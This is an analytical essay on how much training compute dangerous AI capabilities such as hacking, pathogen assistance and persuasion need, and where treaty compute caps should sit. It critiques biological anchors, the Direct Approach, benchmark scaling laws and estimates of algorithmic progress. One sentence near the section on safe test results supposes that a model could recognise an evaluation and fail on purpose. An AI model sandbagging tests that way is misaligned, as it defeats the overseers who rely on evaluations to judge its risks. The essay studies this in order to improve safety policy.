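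These are informed guesses, and the evidence for a small gap is especially weak for narrow capabilities. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that most of this evidence relies on treating intelligence as a single scale. But AI can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, which is why a dangerous capability might appear early.

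The size of the gap also depends on the compute estimate for full automation, so an analyst can't simply move Cotra's whole distribution down by four orders of magnitude. If full automation took only 10^28 FLOP, a gap of that size would put 20 percent automation at 10^24 FLOP, but developers had already used more than that without reaching 20 percent automation. Davidson's simulation leaves out such combinations, which lowers its median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude.

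### The curve below 20 percent

Writing exploits or planning experiments with pathogens accounts for a small share of the world's mental work, so AI might learn to do either one long before it can do 20 percent of all tasks. Davidson's model includes compute requirements for levels below 20 percent, but a critic who examined its code found that they are calculated from the estimates for 20 percent and full automation. The code takes u, the seventh root of the gap between those two estimates, and divides the requirement for full automation, T, by powers of u. The table shows the results for Davidson's best guesses and for a case in which full automation takes a thousand times more compute while the 20 percent figure stays the same.

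| Share of tasks | Formula | T = 10^36, gap = 10^4 | T = 10^39, gap = 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | T | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | T / u^4 | 5 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 20% | T / u^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | T / u^8.5 | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 5% | T / u^9.5 | 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 0% | T / u^10.5 | 10^30 | 3 × 10^28 |

Deciding that the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought gives no information about the easy ones, yet in the model it cuts the compute for the easiest 5 percent by a factor of twelve. The critic found that this change made the model reach 6 percent automation about two and a half years sooner, and proposed setting the lower figures as fixed fractions of the 20 percent figure instead. Davidson's defence is that if the harder tasks are close together in difficulty, the easier ones probably are too. That is a sensible default without other information, but it isn't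 evidence about any particular task.

The default curve also covers the whole range from no automation to 20 percent automation in two orders of magnitude of compute. According to the critic, Davidson expects in his full report that the compute gap between about 1 percent and 20 percent is at least roughly as large as the gap between 20 and 100 percent. On that view, AI could do the first 1 percent of tasks at about 10^28 FLOP or less, whereas in the code it can do none below 10^30. For a capability in this range, using Davidson's stated view instead of his code changes the estimate at least a hundredfold.

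### Hacking and pathogens in an ordering by economic value

Even an accurate curve wouldn't show where a particular capability belongs on it. Suppose writing exploits makes up a thousandth of the value of all cognitive work. An AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work by value, but can't write exploits, would reach 20.1 percent by learning to write them. The two percentages are practically the same, so a regulator couldn't tell from them whether the AI is dangerous.

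Davidson's list of what makes a task easy for AI is more helpful. The list, in the companion post, includes tasks that resemble pretraining, have plenty of data, reward memorising, give quick feedback, and have answers that are easier to check than to find. It also includes tasks where mistakes do little harm and where the AI doesn't have to transfer skills from simulation to the real world. Exploit-writing has nearly all these features. Davidson's definition of "readily" also assumes that a firm reorganises around the AI, which an attacker doesn't have to do. Helping a novice in a laboratory rewards memorising too, but the advice is slow to check and has to work with real materials. The list therefore suggests that AI will be able to hack before it can give this kind of help, but it gives no estimate of how much less compute hacking needs.

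Developers' incentives could also change the order. Davidson expects companies to train AI for economically valuable tasks rather than for seizing power. This might delay some dangerous capabilities, but not those that share skills with paid work, such as finding software flaws. He also says his framework can't directly predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, though both may be correlated with things it can predict.

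Subtracting a gap from Cotra's estimate keeps its errors about brain size and horizon length, and adds seven orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the gap. The method makes the most sense for automated AI research, because that capability is a share of a definable body of work. Davidson guesses that AI able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks could do 20 to 40 percent of those in AI research. Replacing a whole research staff is close to full automation, so the gap to subtract is small. For hacking or help with pathogens, the method establishes little more than that the capability probably appears below 10^36 FLOP, which Cotra's model already implied.

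### Fitting a curve to test scores

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the best, proposes that developers measure the relation between compute and dangerous skills directly. A company that adopts it promises to fit scaling laws that forecast how much training compute its models would need to pass certain warning scores. METR leaves the scores blank but says they should be well below what human experts achieve. The suggested tests include questions about laboratory protocols for biology, Cybench for hacking, and programming or machine-learning tasks for AI research.

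The company would discuss its forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once a model passed a warning score, the company would begin more demanding tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. It would repeat these tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every six months in case better techniques had improved its models without new pretraining.

Test scores can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent, so researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

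Score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the scores of existing models. Suppose a developer's models score 10 percent at 10^23 FLOP and 20 percent at 10^24. The curve through these points reaches 50 percent at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Small errors in scores at the bottom of the curve can change the compute estimate a lot. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 10 percent has a standard error of three percentage points. If the smaller model's true score were 8 percent, the curve would reach 50 percent at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and if it were 12 percent, at 2 × 10^26. This tenfold range is still far narrower than anything the original models produce for a single skill.

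*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such curves predict the scores of later models. It used 38 language models with results on six general tests, fitting curves to the earlier models and comparing the predictions with the later models' scores. Some curves predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a summary of results on several tests or a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

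| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Chatbot Arena ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a summary of other tests | 10.5 | 8.2 |

On the example curve, an error of 12 points near the middle corresponds to a factor of about four in compute. An error of that size would fit within the two orders of magnitude that MIRI's thresholds span. But the backtests tested predictions only a short way ahead, sometimes two months, and included few frontier models.

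Release date gave the most accurate forecasts, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. This is a problem for setting a cap, because a treaty can limit FLOP but can't stop developers from using newer algorithms. Compute was more accurate than date in a separate comparison that included models behind the frontier and predicted test scores directly from each measure. Its error was 10.2 points, against 14.6 for date.

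Pimpale and colleagues had to forecast the capabilities of AI agents from dates instead of training compute, because companies no longer published the compute for most frontier models. They ran 17 models on Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and used METR's results for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They expected models with the best publicly known tools and prompts to reach 90 percent on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench in the same month, with a wider interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

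Their results also show how much a score depends on things other than training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with their simple set of tools and 62 percent with another group's more elaborate set. On the example curve, a gain of that size would take thirty times the training compute.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss falls smoothly even for small models, but a test score can stay near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise quickly, or it can fall. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39 percent). On the rest, they were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over some or all of the range.

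Small changes in method could reverse a result. On one question-answering test, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training datasets looked better. Another test had an irregular trend in one study but a clean trend in a second study, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. However, Lourie and colleagues counted sudden S-shaped rises as unpredictable, so a sigmoid might describe some of the 28 irregular tasks. Their evidence is a good reason to check that each test has a trend before extrapolating from it, but it doesn't show that most scores are unpredictable by any method.

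Other researchers have since found conditions under which prediction works better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, whatever their size or design. A laboratory that keeps its training data fixed can therefore predict loss from compute, and then scores from loss. An outsider can't use this method to compare models from different companies, because their training data differs.

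*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the score that only 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. An estimate for the best models is close to what a regulator needs, because onset compute depends on the most efficient method available. At 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, the estimated score is 42 percent on graduate-level science questions and 54 percent on hard mathematics problems.

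They then checked whether curves fitted to one period still held for models released in the next few months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve, so the compute needed for a given score was falling, and a cap based on that curve would soon be too high. The four stable results are reassuring only over short periods, and the check didn't extend beyond the range of compute used for fitting. The curves are also based only on the original model's pretraining compute, and models using a method that few developers had tried could score well above them.

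The most promising way to handle scores near zero is to make the test easier by a known amount. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, either the beginning or a random selection of words. They also tried letting a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Small models that had failed without help began to succeed, and their scores rose smoothly with the size of the hint. A larger hint had much the same effect as more training compute, so they could fit one curve to both and use it to estimate the score without a hint.

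One test used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to predict how a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would score on school mathematics problems. The large model scored 25.9 percent. The prediction was within three points, while an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. When fitted to only the two smallest models of one family, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent.

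This is strong evidence that some apparently sudden abilities are predictable from models a thousand times smaller. But the result depends on careful measurement. The average error in the school mathematics forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the researchers used only the original models, most of them trained just once at each size. The method also needs verified solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues haven't yet tried it on tests of dangerous capabilities. They suggest that an agent could start partway through a successful attempt, which would suit simulated break-ins. For work with pathogens, developers would have to use harmless laboratory tasks, because writing out solutions to dangerous ones would create dangerous instructions.

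### Persuasion and training compute

Persuasion is the clearest case of a potentially dangerous capability being measured against compute, because researchers can measure the effect on people rather than rely on a substitute test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. The 17 base models ranged from about 7 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

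Ten times more compute increased the average change of opinion by 1.59 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.07 to 2.13. Among models that the researchers had further trained in the same way, the increase was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had further trained by their own methods, it was 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85, so there was no reliable trend.

Even this large sample leaves a wide range for onset compute, because the slope is shallow. Suppose a regulator considers a shift of 15 points dangerous. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved 8.62 points with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the average slope, reaching 15 would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and the ends of the slope's interval give 4 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^31. But the March 2025 version, which Hackenburg and colleagues treat as equal in compute, achieved 11.76 points. Starting from that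 version lowers the average-slope estimate to about 4 × 10^27.

Further training aimed at persuasion had a similar effect. When the researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, a small model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9. It was then at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much compute to train. A cap on pretraining would not prevent most of this gain.

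The shape of the curve is uncertain as well. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 25,982 American adults were shown either no message or one short message from a person or one of 24 language models. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 2.9 points. The researchers then compared five types of curve. Four of them predicted models left out of the fit about equally well, with errors between 1.39 and 1.51, but these curves diverge beyond the data. The preregistered curve implies that a model a hundred times larger than the frontier models, which the researchers assumed to have 300 billion parameters, would be 5.8 points more persuasive than those models, while the best-fitting curve implies a gain of 1.25 points.

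The flattening may have occurred because larger models persuaded better mainly by writing coherent messages on the assigned subject, which the best models already did perfectly. The limit may apply only to single messages. In the later experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a message it had written.

### Scores that rise without more pretraining

The best-known trends in hacking ability track models by release date. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later, its estimate was 4.7 months. An analyst can use such a trend to forecast when models will pass a threshold, but the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

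Test scores also depend on how much computation a model may use during the test. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily with each multiplication of run-time computation, and the researchers saw no plateau. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do. If developers test all their models on small budgets, the curve will overestimate the training compute at which a hacking capability appears. If they give only the newest models large budgets, the curve will be too steep.

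Further training causes the same problem for biology scores. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same pretraining loss, so a curve from loss to scores would predict the same result for both. On BioLP-Bench, a test of understanding laboratory protocols, METR lists scores of 20 percent for GPT-4o, 33 percent for o1 and 38.4 percent for the average expert. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning apparently closed most of the gap to the experts without lowering the pretraining loss. A scaling law for such a test would have to include the compute used after pretraining, or apply only to models that had all received the same further training.

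An analyst who bases the estimate on measured scores, instead of on brains or imitation, keeps only one idea from biological anchors, that more training compute produces more ability. The analyst no longer needs the brain's rate of computation, the horizon length or the length of a human upbringing. More of the Direct Approach remains useful, because its scaling law can still predict a larger model's loss, and a second curve can turn that loss into a score. Pimpale and colleagues use the Chinchilla law in a related way, to put models with different balances of size and data on a common scale of compute. The floor of the scaling law no longer has to equal the true entropy of text, because the analyst is not calculating how long a judge would take to recognise the model's writing. The analyst also no longer needs the required length of text or the slowdown factor.

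Someone still has to choose the score that counts as a warning, since scaling laws don't determine it. On the example curve, a model reaches 30 percent at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 50 percent at 5 × 10^25, so choosing 50 percent instead of 30 raises the compute estimate tenfold.

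## Upper bounds and the removal of low compute values

A precautionary limit on training has to be lower than the smallest amount of compute that might produce a dangerous capability. Biological anchors and the Direct Approach are better at estimating how much compute would be enough than the smallest amount that might be. Both models remove low values from their distributions, on the grounds that transformative AI would already exist if so little compute were enough. That is sensible for transformative AI, but it can make an estimate for a dangerous capability far too high.

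### How much compute would be enough

Barnett and Besiroglu call their result a soft upper bound, and Epoch AI thinks it is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement, as long as models that produce text token by token remain dominant. To turn the bound into an estimate, its interactive model shrinks each value's distance from 10^25 FLOP to five sevenths, measured in orders of magnitude. A bound of 10^35 FLOP becomes an estimate of about 10^32:

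25 + (35 − 25) × 5/7 ≈ 32.1

Below 10^25 FLOP, this adjustment raises the bound instead of lowering it, turning 10^22 FLOP into an estimate of 7 × 10^22. This hardly matters for transformative AI, because the model gives little weight to such low values, but anyone retargeting the model to a narrow capability would have to remove the adjustment. For a single skill, the gap between a sufficient amount of compute and the true requirement can also be much wider than a few orders of magnitude. AlphaStar's training used almost ten orders of magnitude less compute than the whole-brain version of Cotra's formula gives.

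Cotra is also most confident about the high end. She gives a 90 percent chance that the evolution anchor's amount of compute or less would be enough, and about 80 percent for the long-horizon anchor. She thinks someone could defend 75 percent instead of 90, but she doesn't see how anyone could defend 50 percent or less. She considers the division of the 90 percent among the anchors more debatable, because it depends on intuitions that differ from person to person. The chance that a small amount of compute is enough depends entirely on that division.

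Finding that rerunning evolution would take more compute than expected doesn't make it less likely that a model can be trained to write exploits with little compute. But a forecaster who spreads probability evenly between today's training runs and an amount that is surely enough would lower the probability of the small values. If that amount is 20 orders of magnitude above today's runs, each order gets 5 percent. If it is 40 orders above, each gets 2.5 percent.

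Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting bounds. Biological anchors leave out factors that are almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of setting up the training for the hardest tasks, whereas a climate model, as he understands it, tries to include every major factor that affects temperature. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, because developers could by then afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing. He puts the probability of its arrival at 50 percent by 2060 and at least 10 percent by 2036, though he finds that every argument he has heard for 2036 needs several uncertain things to go right.

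The forecast also did worst at the early end. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast.

Cotra knew that her method was biased towards late dates, since developers might find a route that needs less compute. In passages quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she still treats her results as rough central estimates, because other errors push in the opposite direction. In the short term, for example, a shortage of data, robustness testing or compliance with regulations could delay transformative AI after the compute became affordable. An attacker doesn't have to make a model robust or comply with regulations, so these delays offset less of the bias when the target is a dangerous capability.

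### Cotra's cut below 10^23 FLOP

Some of Cotra's original distributions gave a noticeable probability to amounts of compute that companies had already used or could easily buy. AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019 by her account, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars. She reasoned that if this much compute had been enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, or at least trained models with a massive economic effect.

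She therefore set the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to zero. Between 10^23 and 10^27, she applied a discount that shrinks evenly with each order of magnitude, so 10^24 keeps a quarter of its probability, 10^25 keeps half, and 10^27 keeps all of it. She then rescaled each distribution to total 100 percent.

She calls this an "efficient markets" argument and supports it by observing that technology usually improves gradually. If a slightly larger run than AlphaStar's could produce transformative AI, the value AI adds to the economy would jump very quickly from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions.

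Removing low compute values eliminated about 30 percent of the probability in the lifetime anchor and about 10 percent in the short-horizon anchor. The other anchors each lost less than 5 percent. The two anchors that lost the most are the ones that allow for low compute, and a regulator choosing a cap needs those most.

The cut also applies only to 2020 algorithms. Cotra notes that less than 10^23 FLOP might be enough in later years, so an analyst can't use the same cut for an estimate dated 2026.

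### How the Direct Approach accounts for absence

The Direct Approach has the same problem with low values. Barnett and Besiroglu considered removing all values below the largest training run so far, which was about 10^25 FLOP when they wrote. They rejected this because the probability would jump from zero to a substantial value at that point. If 10^25 FLOP has not produced anything like transformative AI, then 2 × 10^25 should also seem less likely to be enough. They knew of no principled way to decide how much less likely.

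Their solution is to treat transformative AI as an event that arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the size of the largest training runs:

Arrivals per year = (C / C₀)^0.3

C is the compute of the largest runs at the time, and C₀ is the compute at which one would expect transformative AI to arrive within about a year. Epoch AI simplifies the history of AI to eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. If C₀ is 10^25, the expected number of arrivals over those eleven years is:

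8 × (10^−8)^0.3 + 2 × (10^−2)^0.3 + 1 ≈ 1.53

The chance of no arrival is then e^−1.53, or 22 percent, so this value of C₀ keeps 22 percent of its original weight before the model rescales all the weights to total 100 percent. The model uses the updated weights to calculate the chance that transformative AI arrives within a year at each level of compute.

Epoch AI fixed the exponent at 0.3, saying it "merely determines the smoothing of the update". The table shows how much weight different values of C₀ keep with other exponents.

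| C₀ (FLOP) | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.4% | 0.2% | Practically 0% |
| 10^25 | 3% | 22% | 36% |
| 10^27 | 11% | 68% | 99% |
| 10^30 | 33% | 95% | 100% |

With an exponent of 1, the evidence hardly distinguishes between 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP, but an exponent of 0.1 cuts the odds of 10^27 relative to 10^30 to a third of what they were. Nothing in the history of AI determines which exponent is right. The choice matters little for a forecast centred on 10^32 FLOP or more, but a training cap would fall in the range where it matters most.

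### Applying these updates to a dangerous capability

Both updates assume that somebody would have tried to build the system, that others would have noticed if it worked, and that this hasn't happened.

These assumptions fit automated AI research best, because an AI company would profit enormously from replacing its research staff and would almost certainly notice if it had done so. The assumptions fit hacking less well. There is a market for software flaws, since security firms pay for them, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency that got a model to write good exploits would keep quiet about it. The argument from markets fails completely for help with pathogens, because no company can sell that service, few people want it, and those who do may fail because they lack a laboratory rather than advice.

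A dangerous capability can also arise without any demand for it, as a side effect of training a general model. By the time anyone asks whether 10^25 FLOP is enough for the capability, a company may have trained a general model with that much compute and sold access to it for a year without anyone testing it for the capability.

In the Direct Approach's arrival process, eleven years without transformative AI are informative because companies were trying to build valuable AI the whole time. For a dangerous capability, only the time that competent people spent looking for it should count. If they looked for a tenth of those years, the expected number of discoveries for a C₀ of 10^25 falls from 1.53 to 0.153, and that value keeps 86 percent of its weight instead of 22 percent.

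Some dangerous capabilities have already appeared. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for hacking. Once a model has a capability, the compute used to train it is an upper bound on the compute needed for that capability to appear, so the analyst should remove the values above that bound instead of those below.

The difference can be large. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a capability is equally likely to first appear at any order of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^31 FLOP.

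| Update | Median onset (FLOP) | Chance that onset is below 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 30% |
| Cotra's cut and discount | 10^28 | 2% |
| A model trained with 10^27 FLOP has the capability | 10^24 | 50% |

An analyst who reused Cotra's spreadsheet without changing this step would conclude that MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is almost certainly low enough. But once a model trained with 10^27 FLOP has shown the capability, the same starting beliefs imply only about a 50% chance that the limit is low enough.

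### What a safe test result shows

Before any model has shown a capability, the best evidence against low compute values is a large model failing a test for it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that failures are much weaker evidence than successes. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett of the Direct Approach.) A success proves that the model has at least that much ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to use it. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When another team built better software around the same model, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

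Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed improvements of this kind as equivalent increases in training compute. Most of the techniques they reviewed helped more than a fivefold increase would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase. Adding a technique through further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

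Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP fails a test without any added techniques, and somebody later finds a technique worth a factor of 20. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could then match the larger model's test result. The failure is therefore evidence against the capability only up to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and several techniques together could lower that figure further. This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a claim about a model's abilities as a claim about one testing set-up unless the claim states how the testers used the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that a model might later use newer models as tools, which no test at the time of release can cover.

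A model's failure on a test is more reassuring if the test usually detects the capability in models that have it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can do something dangerous. If the test detects the ability nine times in ten, a failure lowers that chance to 9 percent. If it detects the ability only half the time, the chance falls to 33 percent. Testers seldom know the detection rate, because measuring it would require models they already know to be dangerous.

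Even a perfect test covers only one way of using the compute. A specialised model trained with the same compute might succeed where a general one fails, so a single failure doesn't set a minimum for onset compute. A low onset compute becomes less likely as more models fail, provided they were trained in different ways and the testers tried hard to make them succeed.

Barnett and Thiergart describe conditions under which a model's failure on a test is good evidence about misuse. The testers have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. This is possible if they have a version of the model without safety training, or can train it further for the dangerous skill, and if nobody can steal the model and do the same. Testers could realistically outdo amateurs this way, but perhaps not a government. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, attackers have much the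 same advantages as the testers. A failure is weaker evidence still for an AI that might act against its developers' wishes, because the model could recognise the test and fail on purpose.

A regulator can conclude that testers of a certain skill, using a particular model with stated tools and a stated budget, had not completed a particular task by a certain date. If those testers were clearly more skilled than the people a treaty is meant to stop, the regulator can also conclude that those people probably can't misuse that model yet. Neither conclusion establishes a safe amount of compute for the next model.

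Scher and colleagues base their lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, partly on the observation that models trained at about that scale have so far appeared harmless. This is better evidence than one company's failure to find dangerous capabilities in one frontier model, because a run of that size takes only about a week on 16 H100 chips, so many developers can try different methods. But few of those developers were trying to make something dangerous, and Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms could make models trained at this scale dangerous.

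### Showing that a limit is too high

An upper bound is still useful to a regulator because it can show that a proposed compute cap is too high. If a capability takes at most 10^26 FLOP, a cap of 10^27 FLOP lets any developer reach it legally.

Proposed compute thresholds differ by orders of magnitude. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds four that set a strict limit on training: MIRI's at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold below the frontier, which it put at 10^24 FLOP at the time, the most cautious choice, but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily. Anyone who wants to avoid that burden has a reason to ask how high a limit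 could safely be.

The upper bounds from the original models are too high to rule out any of these limits. The evolution anchor gives 10^41 FLOP and the Direct Approach gives 10^35 for a text of 21,000 tokens, both far above the highest proposed limit. Testing an AI model can give a much lower upper bound. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, including all further training, writes working exploits at the rate a specification requires. Both limits of 10^27 are then too high to prevent that capability, though their drafters might accept this if they care only about a more demanding one. The test doesn't show whether the limits of 10^24 and 10^25 are low enough.

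This conclusion is more reliable than any drawn from a failed test, because better methods can only lower the onset. A limit that is too high today will still be too high next year. The main way the conclusion could be wrong is if success in the test doesn't carry over to real targets, which Barnett and Thiergart also warn about.

A limit of 10^25 FLOP is harder to enforce than one of 10^27, because inspectors have to find much smaller clusters of chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities with more than about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 12 days to reach 10^25. A cluster of 1,000 could reach 10^25 in about four months.

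## Converting an estimate between years and into physical FLOP

A limit on training compute applies to the number of operations that chips perform, whatever methods the developer uses. Both compute models estimate how much compute training would take with the methods of a particular year. Cotra's figures are for the algorithms of 2020, and the scaling law in the Direct Approach describes models from a 2022 paper. Developers have since learned to reach the same abilities with much less compute, so an analyst has to convert either estimate before comparing it with a limit.

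### Effective compute

Suppose a new training method lets a developer match an older model with a third of the operations. Its efficiency gain is three, and 10^25 FLOP spent with it counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. A requirement stated for the methods of 2020 is therefore a requirement in effective compute. If methods become g times as efficient each year, the physical requirement after t years is:

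Physical FLOP = (FLOP with reference-year methods) / g^t

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains efficiency gains with a curve of ability against training compute. Better methods move the curve to the left, so each level of ability takes less compute. Dividing by g^t is correct only if the whole curve moves by the same factor.

### The error in biological anchors

Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive went wrong mainly at this step. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson predicted fairly accurately how much companies would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper. But they assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about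 200 percent. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

Suppose a capability took 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2020. By 2026 it would take:

At 30 percent a year: 10^28 / 1.3^6 ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP

At 200 percent a year: 10^28 / 3^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The two answers differ by a factor of 150. A regulator who assumed the slower rate would think a cap of 10^26 FLOP was safe by a factor of 20, but the cap would be seven times too high.

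Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown trained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The best one from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

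She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test such as image recognition, but not on a model that nobody had yet built. Such a model might also require advances on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Growth of 30 percent a year means a halving time of 32 months, twice as long as for the image classifiers. This adjustment accounts for less than a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. At the classifiers' rate, 10^28 FLOP would have become about 4 × 10^26, still 30 times too high.

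Her reasons for the adjustment also don't apply to every dangerous capability. Researchers can work directly on finding software flaws, and that work has clear tests and paying customers, so an estimate for hacking shouldn't include slower progress for those reasons. Her reasons apply better to an AI that replaces a research staff, because that job combines many skills and has no simple test.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised this part of the model with two more years of data than Cotra had. He correctly guessed that efficiency would grow faster. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he also called the model overconfident because it gave algorithmic efficiency a single fixed value instead of a distribution that changes over time. His criticism matters because errors in a yearly rate compound. If g could be anything from two to four, the requirement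 is uncertain by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of 64 after six.

The Direct Approach uses a distribution for the rate of progress. Epoch AI's interactive model starts from progress in computer vision, with a central rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.5) and an 80 percent interval of 0.244 to 0.775. It then multiplies the rate by a factor for how progress towards transformative AI might differ from progress in vision. Before that adjustment, six years of progress would reduce an estimate of 10^28 FLOP to 3 × 10^26 at the low end of the interval and 2 × 10^23 at the high end. A range represents the uncertainty better than a single number, but this one covers three orders of magnitude, which is wider than the whole span of MIRI's thresholds.

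### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Measurements on language models have not settled the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. But dozens of statistical models gave a wide range of values compatible with the data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result with two similar ones, a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models.

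Estimates from newer models tend to be higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the 2023 to 2025 models that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute. The compute required fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, including the effects of post-training. This approach suits a compute cap, since onset compute depends on the most efficient method available, but it relies on very few models. Epoch AI notes that the same approach has produced a rate of 30,000-fold a year for one level of ability, which is plainly an accident of the data.

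Its own best guess in February 2026 was a tenfold gain a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold. A simpler comparison implies a smaller gain of two to five times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a general knowledge test.

The table applies several rates to a requirement of 10^28 FLOP.

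| Basis for the rate | Yearly factor | Requirement after six years (FLOP) | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption in biological anchors | 1.3 | 2 × 10^27 | 26 |
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 4 × 10^26 | 13 |
| Central value in the Direct Approach | 2.5 | 4 × 10^25 | 7.5 |
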